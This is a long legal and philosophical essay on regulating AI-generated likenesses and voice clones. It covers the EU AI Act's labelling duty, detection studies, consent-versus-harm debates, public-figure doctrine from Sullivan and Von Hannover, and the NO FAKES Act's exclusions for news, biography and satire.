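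X has since amended its complaint. Ellison has asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X still has not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The December 2025 decision is the latest reported ruling in the case, and Minnesota can keep enforcing the law in the meantime.

### The European duty to label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system professionally to produce a "deep fake" to disclose that the content is artificial, whether or not it concerns an election, is meant to deceive or causes loss. The act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The disclosure must be clear and made no later than when someone first sees or hears the content. Uses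 that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are exempt. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or, for most companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The duty is lighter for an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work. The creator must still disclose that it contains generated or manipulated material, but in a way that does not spoil the work. In the third test case, where a replica of a mayor thanks her city's potholes, a short opening caption might be enough, and a permanent banner across her face would probably be more than the act requires. The exception depends on the satire being evident, so a video that reveals the joke only in its last seconds might not qualify.

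This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50 also requires providers of generative systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it. Providers whose systems were already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

The labelling duty applies even when the person depicted has consented. An advertiser that pays an actor for a realistic replica still has to disclose it, because her consent does not make the audience aware of how the advertiser made the film.

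### Do replicas actually deceive people?

In the best-known experiment on political deepfakes, reported in *Political Deepfakes are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) showed a simulated news feed to a representative sample of 5,750 Americans. Some participants saw a deepfake video of Senator Elizabeth Warren in an invented scandal, while others got an equivalent story as audio or text. Up to about half of the participants believed the scandal, but the experiment found no meaningful advantage for video over audio or text.

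This is a good argument against assuming that a law on replicas will stop voters being misled, since a dishonest campaign could write a false headline instead. It is weaker evidence about fraud. Participants read or watched news about a famous politician, whereas the Arup employee was on a call with apparent colleagues who could give instructions, which a headline cannot imitate. The experiment also took place in autumn 2020, long before current generators, and its videos needed a human impersonator, so the results cannot show how persuasive a replica from 2026 would be.

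In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh and colleagues (2024) report five experiments in which 2,215 participants judged whether political speeches were real. People did better with video and sound than with a transcript alone, because they relied more on how politicians spoke than on what they said. But deepfakes with computer-generated speech were harder to identify than the same videos with a voice actor. As voice cloning improves, it therefore weakens one of the cues that helped viewers.

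People also often fail to recognise fake voices. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, Mai and colleagues (2023) found that 529 listeners identified fake speech 73% of the time. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested newer clones in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Their listeners recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, and judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. The two studies used different recordings and tasks, so the difference between 73% and 60% does not measure how much the technology improved.

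Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested listeners on 80 voice samples, half of them human. Listeners judged cloned voices to be human 58% of the time and real human voices 62% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) provides the broadest figure for video, combining 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 57.3% for video and 55.5% across all media, and neither was reliably better than guessing. Many of those papers used fakes that now look crude, and even the voice experiments of 2025 predate the generators available in late 2026. Participants in detection tests also know that some of the material is fake, which probably makes them more suspicious than someone answering a phone call.

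Poor detection strengthens the case for labels, but a label may not remove all of a replica's influence. In three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a fabricated video confession to a crime or other wrongdoing, and warned some of them beforehand that it was a deepfake. The warning reduced the video's effect, but many people still relied on the confession when judging guilt, including some who accepted that it was fake. A candidate shown taking a bribe might therefore lose votes despite a prominent label. Laws that rely on disclosure alone work only if viewers can disregard what they have watched, and these experiments give some reason to doubt that they can.

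### The honest label on a cloned song

The cloned song in the first test case is labelled, so listeners should not be misled about who sang it. Fraud law therefore does not help the singer, and neither would the FTC's proposed ban on impersonating individuals. Article 50 requires only this label from the producer.

A singer may lose work to a clone of her voice even when the buyer isn't deceived. Suppose she charges $5,000 to record a short song for a company's website, and a producer offers a clone for $50. The company knows it is buying a clone and chooses it because it sounds like her and costs far less. The false advertising claim against Lovo failed partly because Lovo had also sold the voices as clones.

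A legislature could add lost income to its list of harms, but it would then have to distinguish this loss from losses to ordinary competition. A singer would lose the same booking if another singer offered to do the job for $50, and the law rightly allows that. But the producer is competing with her by selling a copy of her own voice without her consent.

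## Is an unauthorised replica wrong if nobody is harmed?

The singer who loses a $5,000 booking to her clone is at least harmed financially. But suppose she has retired and loses nothing, and no listener mistakes the clone for her. A pure consent rule still makes the producer liable. Whether that is fair depends on whether he has wronged her. Several philosophers would say he has, because he made a decision that was hers to make. Critics of broad likeness rights reply that nobody has ever had a general right to decide how other people portray them.

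### A say over one's own face

De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, starts from Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Someone who makes a replica for his own purposes, showing a person speaking or acting in ways she would refuse to, disregards her will. Spreading a false rumour about her does too, so de Ruiter distinguishes deepfakes by adding a premise from the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people are their bodies rather than merely having them. Others recognise a person by her face and voice, and she uses both to present herself to them. De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to "digital self-representation", which forbids others to manipulate data of their face or voice to produce highly realistic footage that shows them in ways to which they would object.

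De Ruiter denies that replicas are wrong in themselves, and asks whether the person would object, whether viewers are deceived and what the maker intended. This test is less strict than a consent rule. If a man inserts his wife into a clip of a late-night show without asking her and she finds it funny, he has probably done nothing wrong, but a pure consent rule would make him liable. The best reason for requiring permission anyway is practical, since a stranger usually cannot know what the person would object to.

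One objection is that biographers and cartoonists often portray people against their wishes. De Ruiter accepts that nobody can fully control how others represent them, but distinguishes replicas by their realism. A hostile biography gives the author's view of a politician, while a replica appears to show what she did. This answer works well for a clip that viewers believe, but less well for the labelled video of the mayor thanking her city's potholes, which puts words in her mouth much as a stage impressionist would.

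### The pervert's dilemma

In 2020 Carl Öhman devised a case in which nobody is harmed. In Kirkpatrick's retelling (*Deepfakes at face value*, 2026), a man uses pictures that a woman has posted online to generate a pornographic video of her. The technology guarantees that she can never find out and that nobody but him can ever see it. This is the same as the second test case, except that the video cannot leak.

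Öhman called this problem the "pervert's dilemma". Most people think it is wrong for a man to make a sexual deepfake video of someone without consent, but also that a private sexual fantasy about someone is normally permissible. If nobody else can discover or share the video, it is hard to say what makes it worse than the fantasy. Anyone who holds both beliefs has to find a difference or give one of them up.

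Öhman argues that a deepfake pornographic video, taken alone, is no worse than a fantasy, but differs from one because deepfake pornography as a whole helps to degrade women. Kirkpatrick objects that most people would think a rich, powerful man also had a complaint if someone made such a video of him. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, points out that an argument about women as a group does not explain why the particular woman in a video can object.

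Kirkpatrick's own answer relies on an analogy. Suppose Anna owes Ben £50, and before she can pay, he steals her chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly that amount. She has lost only what she owed, but he has still wronged her by usurping her authority to make the payment. Someone who generates a replica of a person without consent likewise usurps that person's authority over what their face and voice do. Labelling the replica as synthetic does not make it permissible, just as admitting to a forgery does not make the forgery permissible. Fantasising about someone is different because it creates nothing outside the fantasist's mind.

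The analogy is weaker than it looks. A cheque moves money, so Ben has used a power that belonged to Anna, while a video that nobody else can see doesn't commit the woman to anything. Kirkpatrick replies that Ben would have wronged Anna even if he had died before cashing the cheque. But Ben could have cashed it, whereas the video in Öhman's case can never affect the woman.

Kirkpatrick also has to explain why painters do not need permission. He distinguishes depiction, in which an artist interprets a person through skill, from simulation, in which software uses the person's biometric data as raw material. This protects portraits and caricatures, but it also means that a man violates a colleague's authority if he generates a photorealistic nude of her and not if he paints the same picture, though she would probably see little difference. Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will not share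 his view of private deepfakes, and calls the disagreement an "intuition stalemate".

Benn's argument is narrower and more persuasive. Filming sex requires consent separate from consent to the sex itself, which is why a landlord who hides a camera in a holiday flat wrongs his guests even though they chose to have sex. Benn argues that turning someone's ordinary photograph into pornography also requires consent, because the result is still an image of that person. This argument does not depend on evidence of harm. It does not make every replica wrong, although Benn suggests that replicas in advertisements and invented political speeches may also require consent.

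The step from filming to generating is questionable, because the landlord's camera reveals something real and private, whereas the generated picture reveals nothing. Benn agrees that the picture does not invade privacy, but replies that losing privacy is wrong only when it happens without consent, so the real issue is consent. Someone who thinks hidden cameras are wrong because of what they reveal can agree that the landlord did wrong without accepting that generating the picture is also wrong.

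Legislators can leave the dilemma unsolved, because Öhman's conditions require the image to stay undiscovered, and any image that reaches a court has been discovered. The risk of a leak can justify a ban on private sexual images, but it is a weaker reason to regulate a private, harmless picture of someone riding a horse.

### A performer's living

The economic argument for consent is that performers spend years developing a skill, and if anyone can take the result for nothing, they will earn less and have less reason to develop it. On this view, the law should let them control how the result is used. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* in 1977, after a broadcaster televised a performer's "human cannonball" act without his permission.

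The argument applies better to a performer's act than to a person's face. Post and Rothman (2020), in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity*, observe that people do not produce their features in response to incentives or through labour. A singer can fairly answer that she trained her voice for years, but that does not justify a right for the eighth grader in Wilmington whom Senator Coons promised to protect. If everyone is to have the right, it has to be justified by autonomy or dignity.

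The choice of justification affects whether people can sell the right. If the right is property that exists to produce income, people can normally sell it, and a buyer can then use it against the seller, as in Tennessee. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor who co-wrote that article, has argued that the right is so closely tied to personality that the law should bar or severely limit its transfer during a person's life. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, similarly worry that Denmark's use of copyright law could turn deepfakes into a licensing opportunity. They prefer the approach of a 1982 Spanish statute, which protects a person's image alongside honour and privacy.

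Rothman also hopes that treating likeness as a privacy matter would keep the right narrow. Lemley (2019), reviewing Rothman's book in *Privacy, Property, and Publicity*, agrees that the right has grown too broad but doubts that its history will help to narrow it, because the old right of privacy was itself a property right. A legislature that wants a narrow right will have to write the limits into the statute. It can also answer the objection about sale by requiring consent while forbidding transfer of the right, as China does.

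### Speaking about other people

Public debate is largely about people, many of whom would rather not be discussed. A person who can veto realistic portrayals of herself will use the veto most readily against critics. A general consent rule would therefore suppress true, fair or funny speech along with abusive speech. The EFF opposes the NO FAKES Act largely because of concerns like these.

Post and Rothman base a constitutional argument on this point. People can choose what to make public about themselves but cannot control what others do with it, because in a democracy the public forms its own opinions. They conclude that a right to control one's identity is unconstitutional in "public discourse", which includes news, art and political argument. They allow narrow exceptions for compelling reasons, such as preventing serious confusion about whether someone endorsed or took part in a work.

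They also argue that unclear rights deter lawful speech. American courts have let college athletes sue over their likenesses in one video game, but held that the First Amendment protected the use of Panama's former dictator Manuel Noriega in another. Given such rulings, a game studio's lawyer might reasonably advise leaving real people out. Post and Rothman counted about 18 published decisions on the right of publicity in the 1970s and 112 in the 2010s. These figures show that litigation increased, but they don't measure how many works people abandoned, which nobody can count.

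Supporters of consent can answer that statutes such as S. 4591 exempt news, biography and satire, and that a satirist who doubts the exemption applies can hire an impressionist. Exemptions help, but a small publisher may not be able to afford to prove that one applies. An impressionist may also be a poorer substitute, since part of the joke may depend on how closely the replica resembles its target. The speech argument is much weaker for advertisements, and it has almost no force for a forged nude of a private person, which contributes nothing to public debate.

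### What a harm test gains and misses

A harm-based rule rests on the idea that the state should restrict expression only to protect an interest it can name, such as money, reputation or freedom from sexual humiliation. When a rule names the interest, speakers know what to avoid and judges know what to look for. Post and Rothman blame much of the confusion in publicity law on its forbidding conduct without specifying the harm. But naming a harm does not settle whether a restriction is constitutional, because the First Amendment protects a good deal of speech that hurts people.

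A list of harms will always leave some people out, such as the retired singer and the woman in Öhman's case. The victim also has to prove her harm, which is difficult even when it is real. A session singer, for example, cannot identify the clients who would have hired her, so she cannot call them as witnesses. By the time a victim has evidence of distress or lost work, the replica has usually spread.

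Legislatures can reduce both problems by presuming harm for a class of replica, as Parliament did for sexual images, but the rule then becomes consent-based within that class. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, describes a body of research that places the central harm of deepfake pornography in its creation and circulation without consent, rather than in the deception of viewers. Treating a lack of consent as harm in itself is plausible for sexual images. If the law did so for every replica, consent-based and harm-based rules would be identical, and the mayor could call any unwelcome joke an injury.

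A court can also make deception part of the test for infringing a personality right. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro describe a case in which the German dubbing artist Manfred Lehmann sued a YouTube channel operator for narrating videos with an AI-generated voice. The Berlin Regional Court found that this infringed Lehmann's right to his own voice, even though the voice was artificial, because a substantial part of the audience would believe that he had authorised the videos. On that reasoning, a prominent label might have changed the result.

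### Four interests instead of one right

Post and Rothman propose to stop treating publicity as a single right and to ask which of four interests a claimant wants to protect.

| Interest | What the person complains of | How it applies to the test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Someone took the value of her act, as in *Zacchini* | A poor fit for the cloned song, because the singer never gave that performance |
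| Commercial value | The use confuses buyers, makes her identity less valuable or unjustly enriches the user | The singer's best claim; with an honest label, she would rely on the last two |
| Control | Someone used her identity without permission | Available in principle to all the living people, including the mayor |
| Dignity | The use is highly offensive and humiliates her | The woman in the sexual image, at least once she or others know about it |

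They then ask what kind of speech is involved. The mayor's claim to control fails because the satire is public discourse, but she might succeed if a paving company used the same clip in an advertisement. Claims based on control face no constitutional limit when the user is selling a "commodity", their term for ordinary merchandise rather than a work of expression. Claims based on dignity normally fail in public discourse unless the speaker deliberately misled people. But courts sometimes treat highly degrading sexual material as a purely private matter, which allows the law to forbid it.

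This framing is better than asking whether a law should require consent or harm in general. The mayor and the woman in the sexual image both lack a say over their likenesses, but only the woman's interest is strong enough to outweigh someone else's freedom to speak. The scheme still leaves hard judgements to courts, as Post and Rothman acknowledge. It also predates cheap voice cloning. A song is probably public discourse, so the singer would have to show that the clone takes commercial value from her, and the four categories do not set a threshold for that loss.

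### What people think of replicas

Kirkpatrick and Öhman both appeal to what most people would think, which researchers can at least partly test. For *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults. Participants judged non-consensual pornographic deepfakes extremely harmful, and labelling them as fictional did not make them seem less wrong. Participants judged other deepfakes much less severely if they were labelled or did not show something inherently defamatory, such as illegal drug use. In a follow-up, participants rated making and sharing deepfake pornography as harmful as sharing real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

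The participants' judgements of sexual replicas resemble a consent rule, since disclosing that the replicas were fake made no difference. For other replicas, their judgements seem closer to a harm rule, because they considered a replica much less wrong when it did not deceive anyone or did not damage the person's reputation.

The survey by Brigham and colleagues on creating and sharing deepfakes is consistent with this. Respondents objected most when the deepfake showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought out such material, and answers also varied with the respondent's gender and relationship to the imagined creator.

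Neither study settles Öhman's dilemma. A respondent who imagines a deepfake of herself also imagines knowing about it. Her disapproval of its creation may reflect the shock of discovery or the fear of a leak, which are ordinary harms. To test whether participants would disapprove even if nobody were harmed, researchers would have to persuade them that discovery was impossible, and many would not believe it.

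Surveys are more useful for predicting distress, which helps in deciding when to presume harm, and for showing which uses people expect to be asked about. They are a poor guide to how much speech to protect, because people asked about replicas of themselves naturally think as potential victims, not as satirists or viewers. A majority might well let the mayor ban her video, but free speech law exists partly to protect speech that a majority would ban.

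### Where each rule goes wrong

The four test cases show the errors each pure rule produces. The table lists the more serious error in each case, assuming that unauthorised sexual images and commercial substitutes are wrong and that honest commentary is not.

| Case | Error of the consent rule | Error of the harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled song in a cloned voice | Forbids even a harmless tribute | Allows a commercial substitute if the singer cannot prove a loss |
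| Private sexual image | None, if making it is wrong | Allows it until someone finds or leaks it |
| Satire of the mayor | Lets her veto criticism | None, if viewers understand the joke |
| Dead actor in a film about his life | Lets heirs block an honest biography | Allows replicas that the actor had expressly refused |

The last error is realistic. De Ruiter notes that Robin Williams's will prohibited commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death. A studio that ignored such a wish but labelled the replica and cost the heirs nothing would satisfy a pure harm rule.

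The consent rule makes its worst mistakes when a replica comments on the person it shows, and the harm rule when a replica substitutes for the person, such as by singing a song she was not hired for or appearing in a sexual scene she never agreed to. This difference in use explains the four cases better than Kirkpatrick's distinction between painting and generating, because it does not depend on the tool. Some replicas both comment on a person and substitute for her, such as a song in a politician's cloned voice that mocks her and sells well.

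Some errors are also easier to correct than others. A court can award the singer damages years later, and the producer can withdraw the song. Nobody can reliably recall a leaked sexual image, which is a good reason to require consent before anyone makes it. But if the mayor blocks the pothole video until after the election, the satire loses most of its point, even if a court later decides that she had no right to stop it.

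## Public figures

In the test cases, fame makes the singer's right to her likeness more valuable, because companies will pay for her voice. But it weakens any claim by the mayor that a video damaged her reputation, because voters must be able to criticise her without risking a lawsuit over every mistake. A law that gave all public figures more protection, or all of them less, would get one of these cases wrong.

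### When fame helps the depicted person

S. 4591, the U.S. Senate bill on replicas, gives everyone the same right, but a famous person can usually recover more money. A company that is not an online service and publishes an unauthorised replica owes either $25,000 per work or the person's actual losses plus the company's profits from the use, whichever is larger. An unknown person will normally get the fixed sum, while a film star whose replica is used to sell cars can claim the fee she would have charged.

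The bill's clause on coincidental resemblance goes further, because it makes fame relevant to whether anyone is liable at all. Suppose a studio generates a synthetic detective who happens to look exactly like a real person. The studio is not liable for showing the detective if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the real person either "has not achieved public recognition" or has a likeness without commercial value. A famous actor could therefore win a claim that an unknown plumber would lose.

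Publishers are liable only if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that they are using an unauthorised replica. The clause still matters because the studio will know about the resemblance once the real person complains. The studio can then keep showing the film if he is the plumber, but if he is the famous actor it has to withdraw the character promptly or risk damages. The usual notice that any resemblance to real people is coincidental does not count as evidence for the studio.

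This is a sensible way to divide the risk. A studio cannot compare each invented face with everyone alive, but its staff should notice that their detective looks like a film star, and the resemblance may attract audiences. The burden falls on people like the plumber, whose neighbours may recognise him in a detective who turns out to be the murderer. Some well-known people may also lose out. A mayor is widely recognised, but a studio could argue that nobody would pay to use her face.

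### When fame helps the speaker

On 29 March 1960 the *New York Times* printed a full-page advertisement that raised money for the civil rights movement and described police action against student protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner who supervised the city's police, sued for libel, although the advertisement did not name him. It got several details wrong: the students had sung the national anthem, not "My Country, 'Tis of Thee", and the police had arrested Martin Luther King four times, not seven. Only about 394 copies reached Alabama, and Sullivan did not try to prove that he had lost money. Alabama law presumed injury, and a jury awarded him $500,000.

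In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award and held that a public official cannot recover damages for a defamatory falsehood about his official conduct unless he proves "actual malice". This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and it does not require hatred or spite. Justice Brennan reasoned that debate on public issues should be "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open" (National Constitution Center, *New York Times Company v. Sullivan (1964)*). The Court later extended the test to public figures who hold no office (Teaching American History, *New York Times Company v. Sullivan*). Since 1974 it has let states apply a lower standard to private people, who usually have to prove only that the publisher was careless.

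The *Sullivan* test protects honest mistakes, but the maker of a realistic replica has seldom made one. Someone who generates a video of a senator taking a bribe and passes it off as real knows that the scene is invented, so the test gives him little help. It does protect a blogger who shares the video and sincerely believes it is genuine. The maker would do better to argue, as parodists usually do, that nobody could take the video as fact.

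A likeness right could also let officials avoid the test. To win under S. 4591, a senator would have to prove that the publisher knew the replica was unauthorised, but not that it said anything false or damaged her reputation. A video in which her replica reads out her real voting record could meet those conditions. A critic who published it would then have only the bill's exemptions for news, commentary and satire as a defence, so the wording of those exemptions matters more for politicians than for anyone else.

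### Five groups of people

The term "public figure" covers people who have little in common, though it is convenient for courts and for model providers writing rules on whom their users may depict.

| Group | Uses with the strongest claim to be free | Uses with the weakest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Office holders | Criticism of how they use their power | Forged official announcements; product endorsements |
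| Candidates | Comment on their record and promises | Forged confessions or withdrawals just before a vote |
| Entertainers | Comment on their work and public conduct | New performances; invented scenes from their private lives |
| People briefly in the news | Discussion or reconstruction of the event that made them known | Uses unconnected with that event |
| The dead | History and biography | New roles and advertisements |

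Office holders have the weakest case for a veto because they have power over the people who criticise them. That power also makes some forgeries more dangerous. If someone uses a replica of a governor to order the evacuation of a city, people could get hurt before anyone checks whether the order is real.

Candidates seek the same power that office holders have, so voters have nearly as much reason to examine them. The main difference is that an office holder can usually correct a forged statement the next day, while a candidate may have no time to correct a replica that announces their withdrawal on the eve of the vote.

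Entertainers are famous but hold no public power, and they often earn part of their living from their likenesses. When an entertainer enters politics, the legal treatment of a replica should depend on what the replica is about rather than on her profession. An actor who campaigns for a new law has to accept criticism of the campaign, including criticism that uses her face, but the campaign does not make her marriage a public matter.

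People who are briefly in the news often did not choose to be there, and they rarely have a press office to answer a forgery. The public's interest in them also fades. A documentary might reasonably use a replica of a bystander to reconstruct how he pulled a child from a river, but the rescue would not justify an insurance company putting his face in an advertisement ten years later.

After a person dies, fame affects some legal claims but not others. American defamation law gives the dead no claim, however famous they were. California's AB 1836 gives heirs a claim only if the dead person's identity had commercial value. A singer's heirs may therefore be able to stop a new song in her cloned voice but not a false story that she stole her early hits.

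### The Von Hannover cases

European courts give less weight to a person's status and more to what a particular publication adds to public debate. Princess Caroline of Monaco, whose married name is von Hannover, spent years trying to stop German magazines from printing photographs of her daily life. The German courts called her a "public figure par excellence", according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Balancing Privacy and Public Interest on the Slopes of St. Moritz*, and held that she had to tolerate such pictures unless she had been in a secluded place.

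In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany had violated Princess Caroline of Monaco's right to respect for private life. German courts had allowed magazines to publish photographs of her daily life in public places because they considered her a "figure of contemporary society par excellence." The Court accepted that this label might suit politicians exercising official functions, but the princess held no office and the pictures contributed nothing to a debate of general interest.

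The German courts then began to examine each picture together with its article to decide how far an exception in German law reached. The law normally requires a person's consent to publish their picture, but makes an exception for images of contemporary society. The next dispute concerned three photographs of the princess and her husband on skiing holidays. One illustrated an article about the illness of her father, Monaco's reigning prince, and how his children were looking after him. Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed that photograph but banned the other two, which it thought served only to entertain.

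The European Court of Human Rights, in *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), unanimously accepted the result. Its judgment sets out what national courts should weigh:

- whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest
- how well known the person is, and what the report is about
- how the person has behaved towards the press before
- how the publication portrays the person, how far it spreads and what its consequences are
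- how the photographer took the picture, including whether the person consented

The Court also held that privacy and free expression "deserve equal respect". Political subjects normally count as matters of general interest, and sport and the performing arts can too. But the Court noted that it had excluded a president's rumoured marital difficulties and a famous singer's money troubles from this category.

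A publisher can try to create a public interest by attaching a serious article to a private picture. 5RB's *von Hannover v Germany (No. 3)* describes the third case, in which a magazine had written about celebrities who rent out their holiday homes and used the von Hannover family's villa off the Kenyan coast as its example. The Court again found no violation. Germany's Constitutional Court has held that an article does not justify publishing a picture if the article is merely a pretext for doing so, but judges may find it hard to tell a pretext from a light news story.

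All three cases concerned genuine photographs, and the criteria fit replicas imperfectly. The German courts allowed a photograph of the princess walking in St Moritz, which showed readers where she was while her father was ill. A replica of the same walk would not be evidence of anything, although it might express an opinion about her. But nobody would have followed her with a camera to make it, so the last criterion would count less against the publisher. A European court would probably still be stricter with a replica that viewers took for a real photograph, since under the 2012 judgment control over one's image, including the right to refuse publication, is part of a person's development.

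The American approach is easier for a publisher to apply in advance, at least when the subject is plainly a politician. The European approach better protects a film star whose private life has no bearing on public affairs, but a publisher may not know whether an article has contributed enough to public debate until a court decides.

### A senator, a film star and a teacher

If a replica of a U.S. senator recommends a brand of vitamins in an online advertisement, defamation law may not help her, because the recommendation is unlikely to harm her reputation. S. 4591 would forbid the advertisement, and the FTC's existing rule against impersonating officials probably covers it too. If the replica endorses a candidate for governor instead, the FTC's rule is unlikely to apply, and a state election law may not apply either if the vote is months away. S. 4591 would still forbid the video unless it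 qualified for an exemption, and a forgery meant to fool voters probably would not qualify as "bona fide commentary".

*Sullivan* itself involved false endorsements. The advertisement listed four Alabama clergymen among its supporters, and each testified that he had not authorised the use of his name. Because of these supposed endorsements, the jury held them liable along with the newspaper, and they faced a ruinous judgment until the U.S. Supreme Court reversed it. The newspaper had relied on a letter certifying that the people named had given permission, but according to testimony, the list sent with the letter did not include the clergymen.

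The senator should have as much protection against false endorsements as the clergymen deserved. Her critics can attack the endorsements she really makes, so they lose nothing if the law stops them from inventing others. An obvious joke endorsement is different because it isn't meant to be believed.

In the second example, a realistic video shows a film star crying in her kitchen after an argument with her husband. It contains no sex or crime. If the maker presents it as leaked footage, he knows it is false, so she could probably prove actual malice. But she would also have to show that the video defamed her, and most people do not think less of someone for crying. S. 4591 fits her complaint better. However, its biographical exemption allows "some degree of fictionalization" and would probably protect the same scene in a film that makes clear she did not take part. Under the Von Hannover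 criteria, she would have a strong claim against the fake leak, because it concerns only her private life and only satisfies curiosity. She might also have a claim against the film, depending on what the scene adds to its account of her career.

Suppose a teacher criticises her town's school closures at a public meeting, and ten million people watch the clip. She is hard to classify because American courts can treat someone as a public figure for a single controversy, and they disagree about whether public school teachers are public officials. She may therefore need to prove actual malice if a blogger misreports her speech. But a replica that shows her screaming at pupils has nothing to do with the closures, so she has a good argument for being treated as a private person for that video.

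She has arguably "achieved public recognition" under S. 4591, which does not say whether recognition expires. If a tutoring company generates a teacher whose face resembles hers by coincidence, it can escape liability by showing that her likeness has no commercial value. This defense does not apply if the company's staff used the viral clip to make the character.

European law gives more protection to someone who has made a single speech at a public meeting. The European Court of Human Rights has said that earlier cooperation with the press does not remove all protection, and that a photograph can intrude on an unknown person more than a written article does. A person should not permanently lose control over how their face is used because of one speech.

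### Why sexual images are different

The case for giving critics more freedom to depict public figures rests on the benefit to the public. A real sexual photograph can occasionally inform voters, for example by exposing a minister's secret affair with a lobbyist, but a forged one cannot, because it shows an event that never happened. A satirist can mock the minister's private life in a written sketch or a crude cartoon, neither of which looks like a record of her body. An exception that allowed sexual forgeries in order to protect public debate may also discourage people from standing for office and taking part in that debate.

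Current laws mostly follow this reasoning, with some gaps. The English offences of creating and sharing intimate images make no exception for public figures, although the creation offence allows a defence of reasonable excuse, which the law does not define. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such exception either, but it does not apply if what the image depicts is a matter of public concern. Courts should apply this exclusion only when the sexual act depicted is itself a matter of public concern. If the person's prominence were enough, every senator and film star would risk losing the statute's protection.

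The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue. House Republican leaders held it up to keep Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez from claiming a success before a possible presidential run, according to a report relayed in Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026).

S. 4591 exempts news, biography and satire, but not when a replica shows "sexually explicit conduct", no matter who is depicted. The term comes from a federal criminal statute, where it covers real or simulated sexual acts and the lascivious display of the genitals, anus or pubic area. A forged topless photograph of a senator may fall outside that definition, and its publisher could then argue that it is exempt as satire.

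## Satire, news and biography

A consent-based law lets people refuse replicas of themselves, so its exceptions determine how freely others can use replicas to satirize them, report on them or tell their life stories. S. 4591, the NO FAKES Act, lists its exceptions. American courts would also apply the First Amendment, relying on precedents about a human cannonball's act (Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard), a parody of a liqueur advertisement (Hustler v. Falwell) and a drawing of the Three Stooges (Comedy III v. Saderup). None of those cases involved a realistic copy of a person doing something that person never did.

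### Why realism makes satire harder to judge

Satire criticises people or institutions through ridicule, exaggeration or irony. Parody imitates a particular work or style to mock it. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a copyright case about a rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a parodist has to borrow from the original to make the joke work. A satirist who borrows from a work to mock something else needs a better justification.

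The same distinction is useful for likenesses. A video in which the mayor thanks her city's potholes has to depict the mayor, because she is the target. If a pop star's replica complains about the same potholes, the target is the city and the star is there mainly to attract viewers, so the satirist could have used an actor instead.

The pothole video is funny partly because it looks like one of the mayor's real press conferences, but that resemblance also removes most of the signs that it is a joke. A caricature still looks exaggerated when someone copies it, while viewers of a replica may need the title, the account name and the punchline to recognize the joke. Anyone who reposts a ten-second clip can remove all three. A law therefore has to specify whose understanding counts. Judging the video by its original audience is fairer to the satirist, who cannot control what strangers do with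 it, but people who see the clip later are more likely to be fooled.

### The exclusions in the NO FAKES Act

S. 4591, as the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee amended it in June 2026, excludes five kinds of use from liability, and a publisher has to qualify for only one.

The news exclusion covers a "bona fide" news, public affairs or sports broadcast or account if the replica is its subject or is materially relevant to it. A broadcaster could show a forged confession in order to debunk it, or use a replica to reconstruct a minister's speech at a closed meeting. It could not have a replica of a famous newsreader present the headlines, because the replica would have nothing to do with the stories. The clause does not require the broadcaster to label the reconstruction. The main protection against a misleading reconstruction is the phrase "bona fide", which the bill does not define.

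The exclusion for documentary, historical and biographical works covers a replica that represents the person as himself, unless it creates the false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which he took part. In the 2021 documentary *Roadrunner*, director Morgan Neville used a clone of the late chef Anthony Bourdain's voice to read words that Bourdain had written but was not known to have recorded. The film did not tell viewers which lines were synthetic, and they naturally assumed that they were hearing Bourdain speak, so those lines would probably not qualify for the exclusion even though he wrote them.

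The biographical exclusion does not cover a replica in a musical recording that accompanies a film unless the First Amendment protects the use, which the bill leaves courts to decide. A studio could therefore show a replica of a dead singer arguing with her manager, but might need her heirs' permission to put a new song in her cloned voice on the soundtrack.

The exclusion for commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody matters most to the mayor's critics. It protects a replica used "consistent with the public interest in" those activities, if they are bona fide. If this phrase refers to the public's general interest in having satire, any genuine satire qualifies. If it means that each joke has to serve the public interest, a judge would have to decide whether the pothole video was worth making. The wording favours the first, broader reading, because it refers to the public interest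 in satire itself. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the phrase.

This exclusion does not require the satirist to target the person depicted, so the depiction of the pop star complaining about potholes might be covered too. Unlike the biography exclusion, it has no express condition about deceiving viewers. A forger who invents a confession and calls it satire only after someone complains would presumably fail the "bona fide" test, but a satirist whose joke some viewers missed should pass.

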